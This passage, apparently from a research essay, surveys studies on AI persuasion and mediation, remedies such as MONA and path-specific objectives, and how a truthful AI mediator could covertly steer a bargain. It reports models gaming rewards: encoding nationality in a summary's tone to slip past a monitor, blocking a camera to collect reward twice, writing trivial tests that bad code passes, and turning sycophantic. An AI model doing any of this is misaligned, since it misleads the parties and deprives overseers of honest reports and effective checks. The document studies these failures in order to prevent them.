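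Harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons, mostly from low levels. Disinformation in the Qwen model's social media posts had the largest relative rise, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. With one training method, the share of its sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. The exception was disinformation in the Llama model's posts, which fell from 7.78% to 5.53% although the posts became more popular.

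El and Zou describe the harm as a tradeoff for competitive success, but their figures show a looser connection. The training method that raised Qwen's misrepresentation by more than half barely increased its sales, whereas Llama became more popular while spreading less disinformation. A more modest explanation is that the audience saw only the messages and could not check them against the facts, so nothing in the training discouraged inaccuracy. Some of the gains were real, since people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the original model's in 56% of 925 comparisons.

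Premise 3 therefore holds as a tendency. Training models on approval or success often makes them more misleading, but the effect ranges from trivial to very large, and most of the evidence comes from small models and simulated audiences. Hackenburg and colleagues found a small loss of accuracy when they selected replies for persuasiveness, which fits this pattern.

### Rewarding how a reply persuades

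Developers could use a process-based reward, which scores how a reply tries to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeds. A grader might give marks for covering the main facts on both sides and admitting uncertainty, and deduct them for irrelevant appeals to fear. Of the two example replies, the one that mentioned the landlord's burden of proof would score higher, whatever tenants thought of it.

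The grader has to be able to tell good reasoning from a good imitation. In the first row of the table from Wen and colleagues' experiments, the reward came from a model that predicted the judgments of people who had read whole arguments without a time limit. The trained model still became much better at getting wrong answers accepted. A grader who can look things up, or who has the full file of a dispute, should be harder to fool.

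It also matters who judges the process. One of El and Zou's methods trained the model to predict both which message the audience chose and what the audience thought of each one. They call this a process reward, but it only gave the model more detail about what the audience found appealing. On average, harmful content rose about as much as with the simpler method.

None of these studies trained a persuader on good process and then measured how well it persuaded people, so we don't know how much persuasiveness that training would take away. The loss may be small when the facts support the conclusion, since instructions to inform rather than persuade did not noticeably weaken the debunking of conspiracy theories. It would be much larger for an advocate with a weak case.

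### Giving no credit for changed beliefs

Another method keeps the original goal but withholds credit for some ways of reaching it. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) first mark as "delicate" any part of the world that is easy to do harm by deliberately changing and whose proper state is hard to specify. Someone's political beliefs are an example. The system then earns credit only for effects that do not pass through anything delicate.

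A system's score, U(a, z), depends on its action a and the person's beliefs z. Ordinary training maximises U(a, z_a), where z_a is what the person believes after action a. Training on a path-specific objective maximises U(a, z_d), where z_d is what the person would have believed after some default action d. The system then gains nothing by changing the person's beliefs, because its score is calculated from the beliefs they would have had after d.

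In a toy example, a simulated agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts, but someone is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and scores 10. An agent with a path-specific objective plans as if pushing the person would leave the path blocked, so it takes the long way round and scores 1. If the person falls in by accident, this agent takes the short path.

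The researchers also tested the method on a simulated news recommender whose users grew more interested in whatever it showed them. Users' tastes drifted less than under ordinary training, the recommendations were about as accurate, and training took less than 15% longer. But some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused some drift. The method removes the incentive to change people, which is enough only if a system without that incentive would do little harm by accident.

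The drawback is more serious for a mediator. Suppose the mediator earns a point for each settlement. The tenant believes there is a 70% chance of winning £900 in court and so, ignoring legal costs, will not settle for less than £630. The mediator could lower that estimate to 40% by exaggerating the difficulties, so that an offer of £400 would look attractive. A path-specific objective would give no credit for this, because the tenant would have refused £400 at the original estimate. It would give credit for discovering that payment by Friday is worth an extra £100 to the tenant and persuading the landlord to pay £550 tomorrow.

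But the mediator would still get no credit if 40% were the correct figure and it had simply explained the law, because the objective doesn't distinguish learning from deception. An AI persuader would never get credit, because it influences people only by changing what they believe or feel. Used in this way, the method rewards a mediator for finding better deals but not for correcting mistakes.

A different default action might recover some of the loss. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest taking the default from a policy that designers already trust. For example, the mediator's default could be to give both parties a neutral written summary of the law. The calculation would then use the beliefs the parties would hold after reading the summary, so the mediator would get credit for settlements that accurate information made possible, but not for changing the parties' beliefs any further.

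Nobody can observe those beliefs directly, so someone would have to estimate them. The researchers show that experiments generally cannot measure path-specific effects over more than one step, although simulations can if their assumptions are right. They add that deciding what counts as delicate is a complicated ethical choice.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

An AI mediator that is rewarded for each settlement might learn manipulation that takes several steps. For example, if a tenant needs money by Friday, the mediator might spend Wednesday on trivial points because the tenant will accept almost anything on Thursday night. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the stalling part of the credit for the settlement.

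*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to break this connection, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An action's score is its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later, and what actually happens later doesn't change that score. Wasting Wednesday would earn little, because the overseer would see no good reason for it. Letting each party describe their grievances could earn approval even if it brought no agreement that day, because the overseer would understand its purpose.

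They compared the method with ordinary training in three experiments:

- A model wrote tests for a computer program, then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests that bad code could pass. With MONA, it scored lower on the reward used in training but wrote better programs.
- A model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on each loan from its summary. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow did so 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, where a monitor missed it. With MONA, the model ignored nationality and scored about as well as it could without it.
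- A simulated agent earned a reward for pushing a block into a hole. Ordinary training taught it to block a camera so that it could collect the reward twice, and MONA did not.

In the first experiment, nothing of value was lost by using MONA, because the higher score under ordinary training came from cheating. The loss should be larger where a system could find good strategies that its overseer does not understand. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. The loss seems smaller for mediation than for Go, since the parties have to understand a settlement before they can sensibly agree to it.

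However, MONA would not prevent the adviser's omission of the landlord's burden of proof, because training rewards that omission within a single reply. The same is true of sycophancy generally, according to the researchers. The system still has an incentive to mislead the overseer, so the overseer should not be anyone it is trying to influence. In January 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA on the models of the time, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those models' bad behaviour.

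If raters saw how advice turned out, perhaps in a simulation, before they scored it, flattering but bad advice would be less likely to win their approval. But this conflicts with the method above, because feedback based on consequences also makes it easier for a model to learn a scheme that nobody would have approved in advance. In the MONA loan experiment, when approval depended on simulated results, the model went back to hiding nationality in its summaries.

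### Penalising changes in what people want

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a model which adapts to each user may gradually shift what that user wants towards whatever suits the model's owner. The model's satisfaction scores would look excellent because the user would be getting what they now wanted.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to discourage recommenders from changing users' tastes. They first trained a model on records of past use to predict how people's tastes would change under a new recommender. They then scored each recommendation by the user's current tastes, by the user's initial tastes, and by the tastes the user would have developed under random recommendations, which they used as a rough stand-in for natural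 change. A recommender that changes users' tastes does well only on the first score.

The table shows their results for simulated users. A short-sighted recommender maximises the next response, while a long-sighted one plans ahead.

| Recommender | Engagement by current tastes | By original tastes | By "natural" tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
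| Long-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-sighted recommender without a penalty got the most engagement by shifting users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy, but users would have disliked its choices by their original standards. The penalty reduced its engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, which seems an understatement, but some of the lost engagement existed only because the system had changed what people liked. The short-sighted recommender gained engagement with the penalty, though the researchers describe its behaviour as somewhat arbitrary.

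Unlike a path-specific objective, the penalty also discourages changes the system causes by accident, but it discourages good changes too. A tutor who gives a pupil a taste for mathematics would score badly by the pupil's original tastes. Carroll and colleagues accept that their short list of safe changes will penalise some harmless systems, and say they don't want a recommender that tries to keep people as they are. For an adviser, a better standard might be what people would want after hearing both sides, but that is much harder to estimate than their response to random articles.

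### Written rules

Developers also write documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic uses one to train its Claude models and published a new version in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, the document explains the reasons for its values and gives guidance on balancing conflicting ones, such as honesty and compassion. A mediator faces that conflict when one party calls the other a lying crook. Excerpts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* show that the document's standard of honesty includes being non-manipulative as well as truthful. In them, Anthropic also argues that honesty becomes more important as AI systems grow more capable and influential.

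OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI's announcement of an earlier version, said that models should help users make their own decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. It also said that users and the businesses building on the model could override most of the guidelines, within fixed limits. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules against lying and sycophancy at the user level, which ranks below the levels for OpenAI and those businesses. If a mediation company can relax such a rule, the rule protects the tenant only while the company chooses to keep it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) has a different gap, because it says that some of Anthropic's models for specialised uses do not fully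 fit it.

When graders use such a document to score replies, a rule against manipulation becomes a kind of process-based reward and depends on the grader in the same way. Williams and colleagues gave their filtering model a set of written principles, but this did not clearly outperform their other filters. Rules given to a model only as instructions are weaker still. El and Zou's models became more misleading despite instructions to be truthful, and Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Inter-Agent Influence* that AI agents sometimes ignored instructions not to make false claims when persuading.

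GPT-5.2, however, mostly would not promote conspiracy theories, despite being among the most capable models of its time. Outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI's written rules contributed. Such rules are not meant to remove a model's knowledge of manipulation. A model that could not recognise a guilt trip would be less able to avoid using one or to warn a party about one.

### Retraining a model

Whoever controls a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can undo any of these remedies by training it further. Path-specific objectives, an overseer's approval and preference penalties apply only during training. The finished model keeps the habits it learned, but new training with an ordinary reward can replace them. This is probably much easier than teaching a model to persuade from scratch, because the model still has the knowledge of people and arguments that manipulation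 requires.

Retraining can remove a model's safeguards even if nobody intends it to. Williams and colleagues' model stopped behaving safely within a few rounds of retraining, although the only new goal was to please users. A mediation company could accidentally remove safeguards in the same way if it retrained a well-behaved model on its own records and rewarded it for the share of disputes it settled. The company would see settlements rise, but might have no measure that showed why.

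Developers can prevent outsiders from retraining a model directly by keeping its weights private, but they still have to be careful about what they train it on. *LLM Hypnosis* studies users whose only access to a model is rating its replies, and warns that they could use those ratings to change how it behaves for everyone. If a mediation company trains an open-weight model on its own settlements, a safety test of the original release is weak evidence about the retrained version.

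## How a mediator can steer an agreement without lying

A carefully trained AI mediator that says only true things could still favour one side in every dispute. Most of the persuasion described so far has a single target, so one can ask whether the conversation left that person better or worse off. In mediation, both people may end up better off than they would without an agreement, and the mediator influences how much each gains.

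Suppose a seller will accept £60 or more for a bicycle, and a buyer will pay up to £100. These limits are their reservation values. Any price between them leaves both people better off than no sale, and their gains add up to £40. At £65 the seller gains £5 and the buyer £35, while at £95 the seller gains £35 and the buyer £5. A mediator that knows both limits can suggest either price, and both people will accept it. The mediator doesn't have to say anything false, and neither person will know that it could have suggested the other price.

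Under the working definition, this is manipulation if the mediator lets the seller believe that £65 is about the most the buyer would pay, because she then reasons from a distorted picture. She has little reason to suspect that she is being misled, since the mediator claims to be neutral.

### Six ways to move the price

Private information gives a mediator much of its power. The seller would be foolish to tell the buyer that she would take £60, but she has good reason to tell a mediator, who might not find a deal otherwise. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, explain that people hide such facts from each other because both sides share the gains from disclosure, but only the person who discloses risks being exploited. Confiding in a mediator doesn't remove that risk, because the mediator itself could exploit the information.

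A mediator also chooses what to relay. Suppose the buyer says in private that a nearby shop has a similar bicycle for £70, and that he needs one by Monday for a new job. He doesn't mind the seller knowing either fact. If the mediator tells her only about the shop, £65 will seem a reasonable offer, but if it tells her only about the job, she will hold out for more. Confidentiality rules do little to prevent this, because they restrict what a mediator may repeat, not what it may leave out.

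Framing means choosing how to describe facts the parties already have. If the bicycle cost £130 new and the seller first asked for £90, the mediator can describe £65 to her as half the original price after four years of use, or as £25 less than she wanted. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first makes her more likely to accept.

The order of proposals can decide the price even if the mediator knows neither party's limit. Suppose it suggests prices £10 apart, asks each party privately for a yes or no, and stops at the first price both accept. If it starts at £55 and goes up, the seller refuses £55 and both accept £65. If it starts at £105 and goes down, the buyer refuses £105 and both accept £95. The mediator asks both parties the same questions, yet the direction determines who gets £30 of the £40. Either party could resist by refusing an acceptable price, but they would risk losing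 the deal.

*Unleashing the transformative power of deliberation with contextual citizens* gives a mathematical model in which a similar choice reverses a group's decision. In its example, 80 citizens favour one option and 75 favour another. Each citizen sees the issue from one of two perspectives, and half of those who seriously try out the other perspective change their minds. One perspective group has 60 supporters of the first option and 40 of the second, and the facilitator can ask either set to try the other perspective. If it asks the 60, about 30 switch and the second option wins by 105 to 50. If it asks the 40, about 20 switch and the first option wins by 100 to 55. The facilitator in the model wants only the largest possible consensus, so it asks the 60 and overturns the original majority. It can do this in public, because citizens in the model don't change their minds just by listening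 to the debate.

A mediator who drafts the agreement can influence terms that the parties have barely discussed. Suppose they settle on £80, which is £20 better than each party's limit, and a courier will charge £15 to deliver the bicycle. Whichever party has to pay the courier under the written agreement gains only £5, while the other still gains £20. People often overlook such terms. When Yang and Nyarko had pairs of people negotiate the sale of a web domain, only 20 of 158 agreements listed anything besides the price. An AI system then drafted replacements for 75 of the agreements. All 75 replacements had additional terms, and 65 dealt with the practicalities or fees of the transfer.

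Timing can change the limits, as with the tenant who needed the money by Friday. If the seller is moving house on Saturday, she might refuse anything below £60 on Monday but take £40 on Friday night. The timing of disclosure matters too. Yang and Nyarko point out that a buyer with a deadline has to hide it until the price is agreed, but can safely mention it afterwards, when it may help both sides arrange a quick handover. A mediator that asks about deadlines at the start learns them while they can still affect the price.

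### How better guesses widen the choice

People do not always tell a mediator their true limits, so it may have to estimate them, and its errors restrict how far it can safely push the price. Suppose it estimates that the seller will accept no less than £60 and the buyer will pay no more than £100, but each estimate could be wrong by up to £15. The seller's real limit might be £75 and the buyer's £85, so the mediator can be sure of agreement only at prices from £75 to £85. If the largest possible error falls to £5, the safe prices run from £65 to £95.

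If the estimated limits are *s* and *b*, and each could be wrong by up to *e*, the safe range runs from *s* + *e* to *b* − *e*, a width of (*b* − *s*) − 2*e*. Reducing *e* by £1 therefore adds £2 to the range within which the mediator can favour either side without endangering the deal.

Honest mediators also benefit from accurate estimates. If the buyer's limit were £75, a mediator whose estimates could be £15 out could not be sure that any price would work, and might let a possible sale fall through. One whose estimates were at most £5 out could safely suggest £65 to £70. This fits premise 1, that helpful and manipulative influence draw on the same abilities. But helping and manipulating don't always need the same precision. With limits of £60 and £100, even the less accurate mediator could safely suggest £80. Better estimates would help it little if it wanted to split the gain evenly,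 but a lot if it wanted to favour one side.

AI systems may already be better at this kind of inference than people. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026), 38 students prepared for a simulated dispute with roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Each talked for eight to ten minutes with either an AI system or a professional mediator. The AI system inferred their preferences and attitudes with 36% less error than the human mediators. If estimates of the bicycle limits improved by the same proportion, an error of £15 would fall to £9.60, and the safe range would roughly double, from £10 to about £21. This is an illustration, since the study did not measure reservation values. The students also had little reason to bluff, because no negotiation followed.

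The same study suggests that a mediator could change people's limits as well as infer them. The AI system affirmed what the students said in 36.6% of its messages, compared with 18.9% for the human mediators. Afterward, students who had talked to the AI system rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before, while those who had talked to a human rated them as less important. Bergen and Kraus take this as a sign that affirmation entrenched people in their positions, though their study was small and did not isolate its effect.

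If a mediator encouraged only the seller in this way, her minimum might rise from £60 to £75 before anyone suggested a price. In a second study, with 22 students, Bergen and Kraus told the system to affirm less and to challenge vague answers, and the rate fell to 16.8%. The students still became more confident about negotiating, but their trust in the mediator no longer rose significantly. A company that chose mediators by how much people trusted them might therefore prefer the version that entrenches people in their positions.

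### Why accuracy scores miss this

The usual measures of a good mediation cannot tell the possible bicycle prices apart:

| Price | False statements | Agreement | Joint gain | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £65 | None | Yes | £40 | £5 | £35 |
| £80 | None | Yes | £40 | £20 | £20 |
| £95 | None | Yes | £40 | £35 | £5 |

The mediator would get a perfect score from a fact-checker at every price, and also on a test of how many disputes it settled or how much the parties gained in total. Satisfaction surveys might not reveal the steering either, since the seller who gets £65 does not know that the buyer would have paid £100.

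Accuracy is a more useful measure when a question has a right answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups had to select the correct candidate. With each of two versions of an AI facilitator, 26 of 46 groups did so, compared with 15 of 46 groups without a facilitator. Steering groups towards a candidate the facilitator favoured would usually have lowered their accuracy. Accuracy can't be used this way for the bicycle, because it has no correct price.

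Tests designed for mediators can also miss favouritism. *ProMediate* (2025), a benchmark based on simulated negotiations between several parties, measures how far the parties' positions converge, how quickly the mediator responds and how effective its interventions are. A mediator that consistently favoured one party could still score well on all of these. The paper warns that AI systems may treat some participants better than others because of demographic bias.

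A tester who knew both limits could detect favouritism by comparing the parties' average gains over many disputes. A single result would prove little, because £65 might mean that the buyer bargained well. The tester would also need to compare the right groups. If a mediator favoured landlords because they were repeat customers, comparing only older and younger people would not reveal it. In a real dispute, the mediator may be the only one who knows both limits.

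### The Habermas Machine

Early evidence that AI could mediate came from written exercises. In *Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024), evaluators read 50 invented disputes and rated GPT-4o's messages at least as good as human ones in 84% of cases. But neither the evaluators nor the people who wrote the human messages had mediation experience, and no real disputants read the messages.

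A larger test involved people who actually disagreed. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) trained Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine to write statements that a divided group could endorse, and tested it with 5,734 people in the UK.

Groups of about five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without ever speaking to each other. Each person wrote a short opinion in private, and one language model used these opinions to draft many group statements. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and the system combined the predictions like votes in an election. People then ranked the best drafts themselves and wrote private critiques of the winner. The system used these critiques to produce revised statements in the same way.

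In 75 of the groups, an additional person with some training acted as mediator and was promised a bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine wrote longer statements, but people still endorsed them more strongly after Tessler and colleagues controlled for length. The human mediators were not professionals, so the result is weak evidence of how the machine compares with an experienced mediator.

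Groups also became less divided. After deliberation, the gap between the shares of members who agreed and disagreed with a position widened by about eight percentage points on average. The gap did not change in groups that only read each other's opinions.

A mediator's procedure can change how much weight each side's views receive. Tessler and colleagues estimated this weight by comparing the texts numerically. In divided groups, the minority made up 29% of members on average, and the first statements gave its opinions a weight of 0.29. That weight rose to 0.36 after the critiques, probably because the first statement pleased the majority, so the minority had more to criticise.

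Tessler and colleagues see this as protection against a tyranny of the majority, and participants preferred the revised statements by about two to one. But nobody had decided that minorities should count for more than their share of the group, and we cannot tell from approval ratings whether 0.36 is fairer than 0.29. Despite the extra weight, the majority grew in more discussions (29% to 32%) than the minority did (20% to 26%).

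In a later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and other members of the same team identify three places where such a system could become unfair: the drafts it writes, the rankings it predicts and the rule it uses to combine them. They note that predictions may be less accurate for people who write non-standard English or struggle to explain their views. The system would then, in effect, cast votes for them that they would not have cast themselves. They also warn that AI systems that coach people one to one could build a rapport that makes manipulation easier.

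### Live disputes and signed deals

Newer experiments have tested AI mediators in disputes over money. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, 164 people played the seller of a basketball jersey whose buyer wanted a refund. In the scenario, the buyer and seller had also posted angry reviews of each other. GPT-4o always played the buyer. Some disputes were mediated by GPT-5, some by an inexperienced human, and some had no mediator.

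A model scored how much negative emotion the sellers' messages expressed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average fell from 0.24 just before the AI mediator stepped in to 0.18 just after, while human mediators produced no significant fall. The AI also suggested trades, such as a refund in return for removing a review, in 38% of the cases where it had the opportunity, compared with 7% for the human mediators.

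It is less clear whether this led to better agreements. The AI mediator seemed to achieve larger joint gains than human mediators when the two sides cared about different issues, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. About 47% of disputes ended without agreement under the AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% under a human, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

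Both kinds of mediator could see what each side wanted, much like the mediator who knows the limits in the bicycle example. In disputes with room for trades, the AI mediator's advantage was statistically significant for the sellers' gains but not for the buyers'. The experiment did not test whether these two effects differed, so the result does not show favouritism, but detecting favouritism would require comparing the two sides' gains in this way.

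Yang and Nyarko instead brought in the AI system only after people had agreed on a deal. It interviewed the buyer and seller of the web domain separately, then proposed a replacement that took effect only if both accepted. Both accepted in 65 of 75 pairs. People whose deals went through this process rated their satisfaction 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale than a comparison group who kept their original deals. Some of this difference may have come from the attention of an interview, which the comparison group did not receive.

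The proposals left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 pairs, so the AI system rarely changed what each side had already won. It could still have influenced who benefited from the new terms. In the bicycle example, a seller who had agreed on £80 and could refuse any change could block a cut to £65. But if an extra term created £15 of new value, the mediator could draft it so that she got £1 and the buyer got £14, and she would have little reason to refuse. Yang and Nyarko measured satisfaction rather than the value of the terms, so their results cannot show how evenly the AI system shared the new gains.

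### Steering that nobody asked for

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence of an AI mediator steering an outcome. In the larger of its two studies, 675 people in groups of three decided how to divide donations among charities, with real money at stake. They had five minutes for each discussion, with one of two AI facilitators or none. One facilitator mainly summarised the discussion, and the other asked questions and looked for problems such as agreement reached too early.

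Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, but the Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less under the questioning facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points less under the summarising one. Participants still preferred having a facilitator and often said it made the discussion more inclusive, although participation did not become more balanced.

Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators often restated unusual proposals, which gave the group a number to start from. A mediator could have the same effect on the bicycle sale just by including the buyer's first offer of £65 in an accurate summary. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and nobody had told the facilitators to favour any charity. The result is therefore evidence that a facilitator can shift money without being asked to, but it does not show how much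 one could shift on purpose.

A mediator that rewords messages can also slant them. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026), nine language models drafted or improved social media posts on 13 contested topics. They were instructed to preserve the writer's meaning, but they shifted the text in consistent directions, for example towards gun control and against atheism.

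Tsirtsis and colleagues then modelled what happens when people keep reading each other's edited opinions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the AI system turns an opinion *x* into *mx* + (1 − *m*)*ν*, where *ν* is the opinion it pulls towards and *m* is how much of the original survives. At each step, people give a weight of *λ* to their own starting opinion and 1 − *λ* to the edited opinions they see. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced across the network, the final shift in average opinion equals the bias from a single round of editing multiplied by

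(1 − *λ*) / (*λ* + (1 − *λ*)(1 − *m*)).

With *λ* = 0.3 and *m* = 0.9, the multiplier is about 1.9, so a bias that would shift average opinion by 0.05 in one round would eventually shift it by about 0.095. In simulations on real social networks, the eventual shift was up to 8.9 times the initial bias. These figures come from a model, not from observing people change their minds. Two people in a dispute would also have more reason than social media users to object if a mediator distorted their messages. But if each party in a long mediation replies to an edited version of the other's last message, small slants could add up in a similar way.

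Tsirtsis and colleagues also audited a feature on the social network X that uses the AI model Grok to explain posts. They reproduced it from X's published instructions and ran it on 39 posts in favour of abortion rights and 39 against. Grok's claims supported the position in favour 35% of the time and the position against most of the time. The researchers traced the difference to one line of the instructions: "provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". When they removed that line, the bias was no longer statistically significant. A mediation company could bias its mediator with a similar line, even one that included an instruction to be truthful, and the parties would not normally see it.

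AI systems can also redirect a group when they take part as ordinary members. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 24 participants repeatedly paired up and tried to converge on a description of an abstract shape. When 3 of the 24 were AI agents, the group reached a slightly stronger consensus than an all-human group, and the agents mostly adapted to the people. When agents made up a third or half of the group, the consensus was weaker. When they made up three quarters, it was strong again, but the people had adapted to the agents, and they agreed less with the final description than people in the group with three agents did.

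A less capable model had less influence on the people around it, apparently because it could not keep its descriptions consistent from round to round. This is some evidence that capability and influence rise together, even when an AI system has no instruction to influence anyone. However, each condition seems to have involved only one group of 24, so some of the differences may come from who was in each group. A mediator would also be outnumbered in most disputes, but one that carries every message between the parties takes part in every exchange.

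No known experiment has measured deliberate manipulation by an AI mediator. Akbulut and colleagues told a model to manipulate people, but the model argued for one side in a conversation with one person. In the mediation experiments, the AI systems were meant to help, and the researchers measured agreement, emotion or satisfaction more often than how the gains were shared. It is therefore unknown how much of the £40 an AI mediator could move from one party to the other if told to, or how often the parties would notice.

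## Rules and procedures that limit a mediator's power

A mediator that knows both limits in the bicycle sale can choose any price from £60 to £100. A mediation service could take away that choice without reducing the mediator's ability to work out the limits. For example, it could promise that the mediator will always propose the price set by a published formula.

### A formula for the price

The mathematician John Nash proposed the best-known formula in 1950. Nash's bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains, where a party's gain is how much better off the agreement leaves them than no agreement would. At a price of *p*, the seller gains *p* − 60 and the buyer gains 100 − *p*, so the mediator looks for the price that maximises

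(*p* − 60)(100 − *p*).

The product of the two parties' gains is 175 at £65 and at £95, and peaks at 400 when the price is £80. Multiplying the gains favours an even split because the product is zero at any price that leaves one party with nothing, however much the other gains.

The formula can cover other terms too. If the buyer pays a courier £15, he can afford only £85 for the bicycle, and the formula sets the price at £72.50, which leaves each party £12.50 better off. If the seller pays the courier instead, the price rises by £15 and the gains stay the same, so the mediator can no longer favour either party by drafting the delivery clause.

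But the formula needs the parties' limits, and each party can gain by misreporting theirs. If the seller claims she won't go below £70, the formula gives £85 and she gains £25 instead of £20. If the buyer claims he can't go above £90, it gives £75. If both exaggerate by £10, the price returns to £80 and neither gains from exaggerating. If the seller claims £85 and the buyer claims £75, the formula gives no price, and they lose a deal worth £40.

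### Why some worthwhile deals must fail

A better formula cannot fully solve this problem. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied a buyer and a seller who each know only their own price limit, in cases where neither can be sure that a worthwhile deal exists. They considered procedures in which honesty is each party's best strategy if the other is honest (incentive compatibility), neither party expects to lose by taking part, and no outsider puts in money. They proved that any such procedure must sometimes fail to produce a sale even though the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

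One way to remove the incentive to lie is to prevent people's reports from affecting their own price. In the bicycle sale, the seller would receive the buyer's limit, £100, and the buyer would pay the seller's limit, £60. Neither could do better by lying, and every worthwhile sale would go ahead, but somebody would have to supply the £40 difference.

Suppose each limit is equally likely to be anywhere from £0 to £100, independently of the other. The subsidy would then average £16.67 per pair, as much as the sales are worth, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller subsidy would be enough. Without a subsidy, the best rule allows a sale only when the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least £25, a quarter of the range. *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade* (Schottmüller, 2023) gives the resulting gains as 27/32 of what is possible, or about 84%. The rule loses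 7 out of every 16 worthwhile sales, but these are the ones with the least to gain.

Simple haggling can do equally well in this example. The buyer and seller each name a price in secret and, if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average. In the bidding pattern that the economists Chatterjee and Samuelson worked out, a seller with a limit of £60 asks for £65 and a buyer with a limit of £100 offers £75, so the bicycle sells for £70. A buyer with a limit of £80 would offer only about £62, which is below the seller's £65, so the sale would fail even though the buyer's limit is £20 above the seller's.

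The loss can be larger when some limits are more likely than others. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best rule always captures at least half of the possible gains, and that no higher figure holds in every case. The theorem also depends on an assumption about how people value money. Garratt and Pycia (2014) replaced it in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* with the assumption that people want the item more as they get richer, and found that fully efficient trade is then sometimes possible.

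### What a better-informed mediator could recover

The theorem applies when only the parties know their own limits. A mediator that could infer those limits accurately would not need to reward honesty, and could propose an acceptable price in every worthwhile sale. An AI mediator might therefore recover deals that no rule that relies on honest reporting can. This conclusion is drawn from the theorem, and nobody seems to have tested it on a real AI mediator. If it is right, a mediator that can infer the limits to save a deal can also use them to choose which party the price favours. Parties who knew the mediator was inferring their limits would also have a reason to mislead it, for instance by sounding less interested than they were.

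A mediator can also recover deals by controlling what the parties know about their own position. In Schottmüller's simplest example, the buyer learns only whether the item is worth more than £33 to him, and the seller learns only whether her limit is below £67. If both answers are yes, they trade at £50. This captures 89% of the possible gains, because people who know less about their own position have less to gain by bluffing. But a seller whose true limit is £60 would sell for £50 and lose £10 without knowing it. Unless she had agreed to the procedure beforehand, this would be hard to distinguish from manipulation.

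*Shuttle diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) models a more realistic version, in which the mediator goes back and forth between private meetings with the parties. The mediator helps each party gradually discover what a settlement is worth to them, and proposes terms along the way. For example, a tenant who has no idea what a court would award doesn't know how much a settlement is worth. The paper shows that this procedure can always reach an efficient settlement, while one without the back and forth cannot.

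The table compares procedures when limits are spread evenly from £0 to £100. The first figure follows from simple arithmetic, and the third comes from Schottmüller's numerical search.

| Procedure | Share of possible gains | What the parties leave to the mediator |
|---|---|---|
| A price of £50, fixed in advance | 75% | Nothing |
| The best rule using the parties' own reports | 84% | Applying a rule that anyone can check |
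| The best rule, with control over what the parties know | 97.5% | How precisely they know their own limits |
| A mediator that knows both limits | 100% | The choice of price |

In this example, each gain in efficiency requires more trust in the mediator. That trust would be misplaced if the mediator mainly wanted money. Myerson and Satterthwaite also work out how a broker who controlled the sale would maximize profit. The broker would allow a sale only when the buyer's limit exceeded the seller's by at least £50, so the bicycle would not sell. Half of the possible gains would be lost, and the broker would take half of the rest.

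### Whether publishing the rule is enough

Suppose a service publishes Nash's formula but lets its mediator infer the limits instead of asking for them. The mediator can then choose the price by adjusting its estimates, even though the formula was meant to remove that choice. To favour the buyer, it could put the seller's limit at £30 instead of £60. The formula then gives a price of £65, the seller accepts because that is above her real limit, and the mediator appears to have followed the rule exactly. The mediator could do this without any plan to favour buyers if its training had rewarded quick agreements and low estimates of sellers' limits happened to produce them.

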